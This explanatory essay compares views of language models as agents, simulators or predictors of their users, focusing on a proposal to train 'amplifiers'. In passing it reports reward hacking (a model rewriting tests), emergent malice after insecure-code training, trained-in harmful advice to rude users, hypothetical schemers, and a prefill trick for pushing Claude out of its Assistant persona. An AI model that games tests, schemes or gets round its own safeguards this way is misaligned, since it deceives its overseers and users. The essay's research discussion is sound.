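# Language models described by what their user would do: amplifiers, simulators and counterfactuals

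## Base models, assistants and simulators

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, but they seem like conversational partners to the people typing to them. Researchers often treat this partner as an agent, a system with goals, one of which is to serve its user. Some treat the model as a system that produces many characters, including the helpful partner. A smaller group treats the model as a predictor of its user, and its output as an estimate of what the user would have written or done with more time or better means.

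Someone worried about a system would investigate different things depending on which description they accept. If the system is an agent, they would want to know its goals. If it is an engine, they would want to know which character it is producing. If it predicts its user, they would want to know what that person would have done. All of the descriptions have to fit the same underlying mechanism.

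### From prediction to an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a neural network over an enormous body of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and adjust it to give more probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next in the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) writes the trained model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is the probability of the token in position i given every token before it. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

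Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that guessing the next word can take considerable skill. A model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue a chess game.

Base models are awkward to use. If you type in a question, the model may continue with four more, because documents that contain one question often contain a list of them. The workaround is to write the start of a script, with a user's turn, the label "Assistant" and a blank for the model to fill. Marks and colleagues cite a version from 2021 in which Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant ahead of the user's question. The examples made a helpful answer the most likely continuation without changing the model itself.

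Post-training reinforces this arrangement. Developers train the model on dialogues in this format so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. In part of this training, the model learns to imitate examples. The rest uses reward. The model produces a reply, a person or another program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A well-known weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests can learn to rewrite the tests.

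### Predicting a text by modelling its author

Andreas argues that base models infer a writer's purpose and use it to predict what the writer will say next. His clearest real example is a small model that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Halfway through a review, the best clue to what follows is whether the writer means to praise or criticize the product. Although the training data contained no star ratings, one unit in the network came to track this intention, and its value predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote reviews with the matching attitude.

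An experiment by Andreas shows why this happens. He imagined an encyclopaedia written by three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. The network's output as a whole was as contradictory as the encyclopaedia, but most individual articles were consistent. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third. Five propositions into an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

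The same thing also works, though less cleanly, on larger models and harder aims. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model in that study gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. The figure rose to 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts changed the sort of author the model was continuing, without supplying any of the answers. Andreas cautions that the experiments involve only narrow slices of belief and intention, and that even with the Professor Smith prompt the model got 42% of the questions wrong.

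### The engine and its characters

According to Andreas, it doesn't make sense to ask what the encyclopaedia model itself believes, because the beliefs in each article belong to the author the model is imitating.

The pseudonymous writer janus turned this into a general account of language models in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, earlier theorists had sorted imagined AI systems into agents (which pursue a goal without further instruction), genies (which carry out orders) and oracles (which answer questions). janus argued that models like GPT belong to a fourth category, simulators, and that the people and things that appear in their text are simulacra. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but the student's wrong answers are not errors in the laws.

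The distinction between a simulator and its characters is useful because many claims about "what the model does" are really about one character. A simulator can write a detective and a murderer in the same scene without sharing the aims of either. If it writes a dim schoolboy, his mistakes are little evidence of what the same model could produce under another prompt. Marks and colleagues show a story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to represent David's ambition, but that is no reason to think the model wanted the job.

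The account fits base models best, but hardly anyone uses them. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* argues that the account is still relevant because a chatbot starts as a base model. Developers first prompt the base model to play a chatbot, then apply rewards and punishments until that persona becomes its default identity.

### A character with no original

A model continuing a speech by Barack Obama has a real person to imitate. In the essay *the void* (June 2025), nostalgebraist argued that the Assistant initially had no such model, because no AI system of that kind existed and so no text recorded how one behaves. The forum thread *Jan's Shortform* summarises the rest of the argument. Developers' instructions and training towards being helpful, honest and harmless constrained the character only lightly, so the language model had to fill in everything else. As people wrote about chatbots,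 their descriptions entered the training data of the next generation, which learned from them what an assistant is like.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes the assistant as a character with a job description but no biography. The paper also cites a finding by Templeton and colleagues that asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated internal features for robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment. These are common themes in science fiction, which may be where some of the missing detail comes from. A long, strange conversation can also supply much of the character, because so little is fixed in advance. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes an early failure of this kind, in which a chatbot talked of hacking other computers and urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife during a two-hour conversation.

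The opening post of *Jan's Shortform* makes the main objection, which is that all this underrates post-training. The critic argues that reward training now runs long enough to build new machinery in the network, and that someone who looks inside a model answering a question about restaurants finds circuitry about restaurants, with no sign of a calculation about what a helpful AI would say. nostalgebraist replied that models do form internal representations of the Assistant, and that these affect behaviour. Training a model on documents that merely describe the Assistant is enough to make the Assistant act as described. Another commenter asked how much of the new machinery builds on the old, and the exchange stalled because nobody had measurements. The objection doesn't affect the historical half of the essay, which concerns how the character began. It is harder to judge how well the essay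 applies to a model with a great deal of reward training. nostalgebraist later wrote, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, that the characters seem to have become less coherent as the models have grown more capable.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, set out the current version of this idea, which they call the persona selection model. They don't claim that the idea is original. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas drawn from its data, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. On this view, it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, just as one does to David in the story,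 though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

The model implies that rewarding a particular reply to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Other researchers had trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and found that it went on to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if slipping flaws into someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, but it is hard to explain if training teaches isolated habits. When the training requests openly ask for insecure code, writing it is not evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear.

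Two studies of models' internals support the first part. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked four personas, including an "evil" one, across 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 7B's pre-training and found that they emerged early and stayed stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotional content equally well in the internal states of base models and instruction-trained models. These results concern what pre-training supplies and don't rule out that post-training adds something of its own.

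*Story Imprinting* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the rule. It describes training GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a story with one of 6,000 stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. Since telling a story on request is innocent, the rule seems to predict that this training would produce a better storyteller. Instead the Assistant took on a character's trait, and further experiments showed that it did so more readily the more the character resembled it. The Assistant seems less separate from the other characters than the simple statement suggests. Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that their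 account is complete. They leave open whether any goals lie outside the Assistant, but offer a coin-flip experiment as evidence in that dispute.

### One reply, three descriptions

Suppose a tenant types, "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler," and gets back a firm, courteous letter asking for a repair within the week.

If the model is an agent, it wrote that letter because it has the goal of serving the tenant and judged that the letter would get the boiler mended. If it is an engine, it wrote the letter because the text so far set up a scene with a competent helper, who would write something of the kind. If it is a predictor of the user, the letter is its estimate of what the tenant would have written herself, given a free afternoon and a guide to tenancy law. This last description rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if a stated condition were different.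 Here, the tenant has more time and information but is otherwise the same person. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training models to be predictors of this kind.

The letter doesn't show whether the model is an agent, an engine or a predictor of the user, but a different request might. Suppose the tenant wants the letter to claim, falsely, that the landlord ignored three earlier complaints. An agent might refuse, argue or quietly tone the claim down, depending on how its goals rank against each other. What an engine writes depends on the character it is simulating. The usual Assistant may well balk, but if the same letter is part of a crime novel, the engine will write the lie for a crooked tenant as fluently as it wrote the truth. A predictor of the user will write the lie if she would, and her asking for it is good evidence that she would.

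The tenant might instead ask for the design of a better boiler. We would expect an agent to use all the engineering it knows, and an engine to use whatever engineering suits the character, up to the limit of the model's own knowledge. An accurate prediction of what a tenant would design in a free afternoon would be a bad design. A good one requires a counterfactual in which she has years of study or a team of engineers.

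Small talk also distinguishes them. "How are you doing?" is a question about the system if the system is an agent, and a cue for the character's next line if the system is an engine. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* concedes that the question is not really coherent for a predictor of the user.

An assistant model sometimes accidentally continues a user's message instead of answering it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only "{prompt}", the placeholder a programmer leaves where the real text should go. An agent intent on helping would have asked what the user meant, but the model produced many lines of Python, apparently because it treated the input as part of a script. Such cases are rare, and they are better evidence about the model underlying the Assistant than about ordinary use.

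### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. One can also treat the tenant as a policy, with letters as her actions. To call the model a predictor of the tenant is then to claim that two policies are close, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a model with probabilities P and a tenant with probabilities Q, it is

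D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x and the answer comes out in bits. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly.

Let there be two outcomes: the letter threatens to withhold rent, or it does not. The tenant would threaten half the time. The model threatens 90% of the time. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits.

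Swapping the two policies gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters, and it matters most when probabilities are at or near 0 or 1. If the model never threatens while the tenant would do so half the time, the divergence of the model from the tenant is 1 bit. If the model makes a false claim in 10% of letters and the tenant would do so in one letter in a million, the divergence over whether a letter contains a false claim is about 1.5 bits. If she would never make one, Q is zero where P is not, and the divergence is infinite. Any finite value therefore means that the model gives no probability to an outcome that the tenant's own policy rules out.

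## The proposal to train models as amplifiers of the user

The claim that a model and its user are close policies can describe an existing model or serve as a target for training a new one. Caleb Biddulph, an AI safety researcher, proposed it as a target in *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, published on 19 June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI safety. He worried that assistant training encourages a model to treat itself as separate from the user, with its own personality and goals. Developers try to make serving the user one of those goals, but they cannot be sure how well this works. He wanted a target that would give a model less reason to think of itself as having goals or an identity at all, so he proposed training it as an amplifier, which predicts what the user would have produced with more time, energy or other resources.

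### From one state to the next

Biddulph writes the amplifier as a function:

(current state + user volition) → (new state).

The state is whatever the user is working on, such as a document, a codebase or an email inbox. In principle it could be the whole world. The volition is what the user wants to happen to the state. Nobody can observe the volition directly, so the model infers it from what the user says she means to do next, from her earlier interactions with the model, and from clues in the state itself.

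Suppose a programmer opens a project where four of the five functions have tests, and types "finish the tests", which gives her intention. The four existing tests show which testing library she uses and how thorough she likes to be, and earlier sessions may show that she always shortens the model's variable names. The new state is the same project with a fifth test, written as she would write it. Unlike the Assistant's replies, this test needs no invented author, because its author is the programmer.

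The function as written leaves out the extra resources, although the whole idea depends on them. One way to put them back is

P(s′ | s, e, r) = Σ P(v | s, e) × P(s′ | s, v, r),

where s is the current state, s′ the new one, e the evidence about what the user wants and r the resources she is supposed to have. The sum runs over the things she might want, v. The first factor is a guess about her wishes, and the second is a guess about what she would achieve if she had those wishes and resources. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. It might know exactly what kind of test the programmer wants and still misjudge what she could write in an hour.

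### Requests rewritten as predictions

Most requests to an assistant can be restated as questions about what the user would do. In Biddulph's examples, a request for an essay on the Civil War becomes the question of what essay the user would write after several hours of research and writing. A request for a picture of the user's dog in a Batman costume becomes the question of what a photograph would look like if the user dressed up the dog and took one. A request for a table at seven o'clock at a Thai restaurant the user will love becomes the question of what the user would do to reserve it if they had chosen the restaurant very deliberately.

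The restaurant example shows that an amplifier can act, because its prediction is a series of steps that software can carry out. A predictor connected to a browser and a credit card can spend money just as an agent can.

Biddulph's translations also add conditions that users don't state, such as several hours of work for the essay and "very deliberately" in the restaurant example. The time allowed would change the essay, from a page written from memory in ten minutes to perhaps a book in a year.

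"How are you doing?" can't be translated into a question about what the user would do, because answering it takes a second party and isn't work she could have done herself. Biddulph's closest substitute is what the user would write if she spent a while considering how the AI is doing. That would give her own opinion of the AI, so a user who believes that chatbots have feelings and a user who thinks of them as calculators would get opposite answers from the same model. Requests for an outside view have a similar problem. A novelist who asks how a stranger would react to her first chapter doesn't want her own reaction after more thought. She would need to show the chapter to some strangers, so the model would have to predict their reactions too.

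### From an afternoon alone to a free assistant

How safe an amplifier is depends on which resources the user is assumed to have. Biddulph considers four possibilities, from least to most weird in his view, and in each he imagines wanting a work of fiction that he will really like.

Working alone, he would probably spend a few hours on a short story, and the model could predict that story. He describes this as a more advanced autocomplete that works on the scale of hours instead of seconds. The prediction has a clear ground truth, since he could write the story and compare the two. The situation is ordinary and involves no other people. The drawback is that the story will be amateur, and more training won't take it beyond what he could write, because the model is trained to match his work.

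*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a working method close to this. It uses recorded human work to train a coding assistant to write only predictable text. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the method keeps the longest one whose cumulative likelihood stays above a threshold. For example, if every token has a 95% chance and the threshold is 50%, the assistant writes 13 tokens and stops, because the likelihood of 14 is just under 49%. A single token with a 20% chance would stop it at once. The assistant writes the boilerplate, and the programmer makes the design decisions. The method doesn't infer her goal, whereas an amplifier that writes a whole story has to guess every choice its user would have made.

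Given a year, the user might write a novel. He could do it, as other people have, but he will probably never spend that long on one, so nobody can check the prediction against the result. The model has to extrapolate from what it knows. One technique, iterated distillation and amplification, approximates the long effort with many short-lived copies of the user who consult one another. The new risk is that the situation stops making sense. Biddulph asks what it would look like to spend a year crafting the perfect email to his manager. To predict that email, a model would need to imagine some reason for spending a year on it, and the reason would affect what the email said.

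**Money and hired help.** With $1,000, the user might take a writing class, hire an editor and commission a few illustrations. With $1 million, he could hire a team to make a film or a series of graphic novels, and give them feedback until the result suited his taste. People often pay for such work, so there is plenty of evidence about what money buys, but none about what this user would get for $1 million. Hired people also have their own goals, and some may deceive the person who pays them, which an accurate model has to simulate too. If one illustrator in twenty would pass off copied drawings as original, a faithful prediction of the finished book will contain copied drawings about one time in twenty. Making the model more accurate won't fix this, because the copying is part of what it is supposed to predict.

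**A free assistant.** In the last case, the user spends neither time nor money. He types a query, and an assistant does all of the work, apparently out of kindness. This describes the ordinary chatbot as something for an amplifier to predict. But nobody knows who the assistant is. An assistant that would betray the user if sufficiently provoked, or one that was waiting for a chance to take over the world, would act just as helpfully now. Biddulph concludes, much as nostalgebraist did in *the void*, that the model has no right answer to match.

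He notes in passing that the assistant now exists, as an AI chatbot. Developers could use the enormous record of chatbot conversations as the missing ground truth, but that record shows what earlier training produced, so they would be copying the character whose reliability was in doubt.

These cases don't form a single scale. Hiring an editor is much more ordinary than spending a year on an email, although Biddulph counts money as the weirder resource. The year is strange because it is so long, while money is dangerous because it brings in other people. A developer could avoid the strangeness of a long period and still accept the risk from other people, for instance by allowing an afternoon's work with a small budget. The loss of ability is harder to avoid, because the tenant who wants a better boiler still needs the engineers, and she gets their motives along with their skill.

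### Why a predictor of the user might be safer

Biddulph's argument for safety starts from the premise that if a model's task is to predict what the user would do, facts about the user determine whether each output is right. In a situation unlike anything in its training, the model can still do what it predicts the user would do. This policy is coherent, and he thinks it is unlikely to involve deception or reward hacking unless the user would engage in them. He gives the example of autocomplete, which few people worry has hidden aims. Even a perfect version would type something rogue only if the user had been about to type it.

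When the user works alone, this premise is secure, because she can do the work and settle the question. His expectation about unfamiliar situations is a conjecture, because training can only compare predictions with recorded behaviour. A model could match every record and follow a different rule elsewhere, so the policy's coherence does not guarantee that the model has learned it. Autocomplete is also an easy case because it offers a few words and waits for the user to accept them. A model that predicts a whole afternoon of work and carries it out has many more chances to do damage before anyone checks.

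The exception for users who would behave badly themselves also covers a lot of ordinary conduct. A tired programmer with a deadline might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and an accurate amplifier of that programmer would do the same.

The argument also assumes that the amplifier's specification has fewer gaps than the Assistant's, because the user's own character fills them in. For example, there is a fact about how the tenant would react to an hour of insults from her landlord, even if the model can't predict it. This assumption is plausible for a few hours' work, but it doesn't hold for the year-long email, where the model would have to invent most of the story even with perfect information about the user.

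Biddulph argues that fewer gaps would help if developers later used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, though he would prefer a competitive method that avoids it. He supposes that a vaguely specified model would start reward hacking after less of this training, but calls this a "wild guess". Some assistants that fit a vague description are schemers, which pretend to share the user's aims while working towards others. If scheming earned slightly more reward, training might easily produce one. He expects this to be harder when training starts from a model that autocompletes the user, "since the user would never scheme against themselves". He offers no experiment for either claim.

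Even the remark about users is debatable. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) treats one person as several selves who are players in a game, and proposes a "Multiple Selves" design for AI agents that uses commitment devices, the arrangements people use to restrict their own later choices. Someone who locks her phone in a drawer at nine is working against the person she will be at eleven, and a predictor trained on her evenings might well help her unlock it. Schrage also argues that there is no neutral default. For an amplifier, this would mean that someone has to decide whether the user's volition is the one she had at nine or the one she has at eleven. These conflicts are mostly minor, and a person who breaks her own rules about her phone is not plotting to ruin herself. The objection therefore counts more against the word "never" than against the claim that a predictor of an ordinary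 user is unlikely to be a schemer. The argument also doesn't show that other people would be safe from a user who means them harm.

### Drafting the post with Claude

Biddulph tried the idea on the post itself. He had asked AI models to turn his bullet points into polished drafts, and they always wrote in the style of the Assistant. That style was so unlike his own that he found it easier to write the post from scratch than to edit the draft.

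This time, he used a trick discovered by janus to make Claude Opus 4 act more like a base model. The trick puts text on the Assistant's side of the conversation, so the model treats it as something it has just written. Because the text is nothing like what the Assistant would write, the model is more likely to continue out of character. He then gave the model samples of his past writing and a rough outline of the post, and it produced its best guess at the finished version.

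He still made significant edits, combined several of the predictions and wrote some parts himself. But he thought Claude had matched his style much better, and that he had saved a decent amount of time without losing quality. He published the code with sample inputs and outputs.

This is one writer's impression of one post, and the post argues for the method. He also built the post out of the model's predictions, so there is no version he wrote alone to compare them with. It would be easy to write a post first and then test how well the model predicts it from the outline.

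The pseudonymous writer gwern, in a reply collected in *All of gwern's Comments + Replies*, asked whether anyone had checked that the trick produced the base model and not "the assistant persona pretending to be a base model". gwern had noticed the same problem with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. The user may believe that the persona has changed when the chatbot is only imitating a different one. A fake base model could look right and still do badly on rare continuations, which are individually unlikely but together make up much of what a base model can write, and much of its value. Rare continuations would matter to an amplifier too, because a writer is recognisable partly by choices that most people wouldn't make.

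The failure that gwern had in mind is called mode collapse, in which a model gives the same few answers where a base model would give many. An entry on gwern's website, *mode collapse*, lists symptoms that include steering unrhymed poems towards rhyme and being unable to produce random numbers. Raising the temperature, a setting that normally makes a model's output more varied, doesn't help. Doubling it takes the square root of the odds between two answers, which reduces odds of 3 to 2 to about 1.2 to 1 but still leaves odds of a million to one at a thousand to one.

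gwern proposed several checks:

- Ask the model for surnames or random numbers many times, and see whether the same ones keep coming up.
- Look at its logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each token, for the extreme skew that is usual in chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.
- Compare its logits on samples of text with those of a reference base model, to see whether they match better than an ordinary chatbot's do.
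- Add random excerpts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to the prompt, and see whether the output becomes more diverse.

Nobody in the thread reported trying any of them.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) gives some idea of what the random numbers might show. It compares the base model Llama 3.1 with versions post-trained in different ways. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at generating random numbers, playing games that reward unpredictability and writing creative poetry. When asked for a random number, they tended to favor 7. People do too, so a model that predicts a particular user very well might choose 7 too often because that user would. The number test can therefore show whether a model resembles a base model, but not whether it resembles its user.

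In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) later recorded the internal activity of several models as they played many types of character. The main direction along which the characters differed tracked how far a model was operating in its default Assistant mode. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to identify as something else. A similar measurement during janus's trick could show whether the model had actually moved away from the Assistant, but it would require access to the model's internals, and someone would first have to find out how an Assistant that is only playing a part shows up on the axis.

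Evidence also suggests that the Assistant affects a model's predictions of the user. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested whether the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones influences these predictions. In base models, the preference was small or close to zero. It appeared with post-training in several families of open models and was stronger in larger ones. Further training on a narrow set of examples could shift it, even when none of them included a user's turn. An amplifier made by prompting a chatbot may therefore predict a user who is more reluctant to do harm than the real one. This would be a prediction error, even if some people would welcome it, and it would be hard to notice in a blog post about AI.

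Repeating the original trial would now take special permission. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company retired Claude Opus 4 from its programming interface in June 2026, but researchers can apply for continued access. Claude Fable 5, released the same month, rejects any request that supplies the opening of the model's reply, so experimenters can't use that method to control what the Assistant says.

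### Oracles, delegates and tools

Biddulph had set out to write a more general appeal for new ways of thinking about language models, and he lists three other possibilities in a footnote. One is a simulator of many people with different worldviews who negotiate a solution together, so that the user no longer makes all the decisions. He compares this to humanity's collective "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI safety term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Another is a model with no ego, or a very alien one. It might be an independent entity that cares about humans but has no reason to care about its own rights. He suggests that Buddhist ideas might be useful here. The last is a narrow prediction engine such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements in a formal language. He thinks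 it is clear that neither would want to take over the world, because neither deals with anything outside its own subject.

Gunnar Zarncke, who also writes on LessWrong, started from the idea that an unaligned AI is dangerous in large part because it acts as a coherent entity. He wondered how much of that developers could remove and still have something that carries out tasks. He suggested three reduced forms of agency. An oracle has knowledge and makes predictions without having an identity or goals. A delegate has no identity of its own but models its user's identity and acts. A tool, which he also calls a service or automation, runs a standard process for every user without "being" that process.

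In the Thai restaurant example, an oracle would tell the user which restaurant she would love, a delegate would book one the way she would, and a tool would put her through the same booking procedure as everyone else. The amplifier is closest to the delegate, since both depend on a model of the user, but a delegate, as Zarncke defines it, does what she would do without any extra resources. If she usually takes the first restaurant she sees, an accurate delegate will too. Biddulph's amplifier is supposed to choose as she would if she chose carefully. A tool, like a narrow prediction engine, doesn't depend on what she would do, so her bad habits can't affect it, but it also can't write a letter that sounds like her.

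Whether an amplifier is an oracle or a delegate also depends on what happens to its output. It works as an oracle if it shows the user its prediction and she makes the booking herself, and as a delegate if software carries out the predicted steps for her. *Decomposing agency* argues that one component of a system can produce useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense, while other components supply the rest of what an agent needs. Similarly, an amplifier connected to a browser and a bank account is part of a system that pursues the user's goals, even if the amplifier itself has no goals.

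## Specifying what the user would do

A developer has to decide which counterfactual an amplifier should predict before training it. Biddulph's four cases, from an afternoon alone to a free assistant, specify the user's resources but leave out other details. The tenant with a free afternoon might know the law, ask her sister for advice or calm down halfway through, and each of these would change the letter. A standard method for working out counterfactuals makes it easier to see what the developer has to specify and how much of that can be learned from the data.

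### Infer, change, predict

The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) introduces it with two sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first case, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and look for another killer. In the second, we go back to before the shooting, suppose that Oswald doesn't fire, and let events run forward, so Kennedy may well live.

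To evaluate the second kind of sentence, Pearl uses a model of how things depend on one another. It contains background facts, u, which it doesn't try to explain, and equations that determine everything else from them. Given some evidence e, there are three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to infer the background facts, which gives P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for the condition X with a chosen value, X = x, and leave the other equations alone.
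3. Prediction: use the altered model to work out the result, Y.

As a formula,

P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σ P(u | e) × 1[Yₓ(u) = y],

where the sum runs over the possible background facts, and the last term is 1 if the altered model gives the result y for those facts and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an essay's score is the writer's skill plus 2·log₂(hours), and a student spends 2 hours on an essay that scores 7. The hours contribute 2 points, so her skill must be 5. If we set the hours to 64 and ignore whatever made her stop after two, the hours contribute 12 points and the essay scores 17.

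If quality is simply skill plus hours, the first step again gives a skill of 5, but the 64-hour essay scores 69. Both formulas fit the essay she actually wrote, and more essays of ordinary length hardly help to choose between them:

| Hours | Skill + 2·log₂(hours) | Skill + hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 | 13 |
| 64 | 17 | 69 |

Both formulas give a four-hour essay a 9, and no marker could reliably detect the difference between them at three hours. An eight-hour essay would separate them, but it couldn't rule out a third formula that matches the first up to eight hours and then levels off because the student gets bored. A model trained on her short essays would do about equally well in training whichever formula it learned, so its prediction for 64 hours would depend on which one it happened to learn.

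A developer could run an experiment that randomly gives some students 64 hours and others two. That would show the average gain, but not necessarily this student's. If the average gain is 10 points because half the students gain 20 and the other half gain nothing, she would score either 27 or 7. Pearl gives the example of patients who recovered with a treatment and would not have recovered without it. No experiment can directly count them, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Both essay formulas avoid this problem by giving every student the same gain from extra time.

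We also have to specify luck, because "what the student would have written" could mean with the same luck or with different luck. *What is a counterfactual* uses a game to illustrate this. To say what would have happened after a different move, we need to know whether the dice would have fallen the same way. Perhaps the student's skill is 4, and she gained a point by stumbling on a good book. By the first formula, she would score 17 after 64 hours if she still found the book, and 16 if she didn't.

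### Why a prompt is not enough

Telling a language model that the student had 64 hours doesn't carry out Pearl's second step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people might use powerful predictors safely, treats a prompt as an observation. The model infers what state of the world would most likely have produced the text, and continues from there. In one example, a model observes Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he is going home to his family, but given that he grew up there, it might infer that there was an earthquake.

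We treat the first Oswald sentence this way, but doing so can give the wrong answer for an amplifier. People who spend 64 hours on an essay tend to be unusually keen and able. If their average skill is 9, their essays score 21 by the first formula. A model given the student's two-hour essay and then told that she spent 64 hours on another may therefore predict a score between 17 and 21. That could be a good guess for a student who chose to work that long, but it is too high for this student if someone just gave her the time.

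Hubinger and colleagues add that a prompt can only supply observations, which can mislead. The writer of a document labelled "64 hours of work" may be exaggerating. They suggest adding accurate dates and web addresses to the training text so that a model can tell a real source from an imitation. A developer could also add accurate records of how long people worked, but few would be for 64-hour essays by people who would normally stop after two hours.

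### Knowledge, tastes and company

Suppose the tenant wrongly believes that she may stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the boiler. If the model predicts what she would write with that belief, the letter will contain a threat she can't lawfully carry out. If she has a guide to tenancy law, she will probably drop the threat. If she only has more time, whether she drops it depends on whether she would think to look up the law. Definitions of what people ideally want involve similar choices. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows people more self-control as well as more knowledge and time, provided that the arguments they consider aren't "hacking" their brains. An amplifier would need a similar condition, because a user given a year to read might come to believe propaganda.

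Some of what the user would learn is unknown to the model. The tenant might phone the council to ask when someone last inspected the boiler. A model can predict that she would call, but it can't learn the date that way. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who devised iterated distillation and amplification, considers a similar case in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where the unknown is the weight of Mars. One could define a person's ideal judgment to include the result of every possible experiment, but a machine would still have to do the experiment before it could use the result. The amplifier should therefore make the call, or leave a gap in the letter for the date.

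The simulated user may also realize that the situation is hypothetical. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a proposal to run a company by having a language model simulate an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that someone was using his answers to run a company, conclude that he was in a simulation, and start to act differently. They suggest choosing conditions that could plausibly occur, so that the simulated person has no reason to be suspicious. Keeping the conditions plausible limits how much extra time or help a developer can give the simulated user.

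**Tastes.** A student who likes ornate prose might come to prefer plain writing after sixty hours of reading historians. If the specification changes only the hours, the essay will reflect any change in her taste. If she wants an essay she would enjoy today, the developer has to keep her taste fixed while her research improves. Pearl has a notation for this kind of nested counterfactual, which he uses to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effects through intermediate steps. In this notation, Y₆₄,ₜ₍₂₎ is the essay she would write with 64 hours and the taste she would have after two. This essay is harder to predict than to express in notation, because the same reading improves her research and changes her taste.

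The user might like a draft after a month and dislike it after a year. Someone then has to choose between her earlier and later preferences, as with the phone locked in the drawer. Developers face a related choice when they write rules about whether a model should follow a user's present wishes or her wiser ones.

If the user can consult anyone she likes, she may well ask a chatbot, but forbidding her from consulting anyone also causes problems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment, so a model has to predict the surroundings as well as the writer. A student who spends 64 hours on an essay without speaking to a friend or opening a web browser is as hard to make sense of as the user with the year-long email.

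### When the user would ask the model

Suppose the tenant would ask a chatbot to write her letter, and that chatbot is the model trying to predict her. Left to herself, she would threaten to withhold rent in 30% of letters. With probability a, she asks the model and sends whatever it writes. If the model includes the threat with probability p, she sends it with probability

0.3(1 − a) + ap.

For the model to be accurate, p has to equal this. If a is less than 1, the only solution is p = 0.3, her rate without the model. If a is 1, every value of p is a solution, so a model that always threatens the landlord is as accurate as one that never does. A similar problem arises when a is just below 1. If she asks the model 99% of the time and it threatens in 80% of letters, she will send threats 79.5% of the time. The model's prediction is then off by only half a percentage point, even though it threatens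 50 points more often than she would alone.

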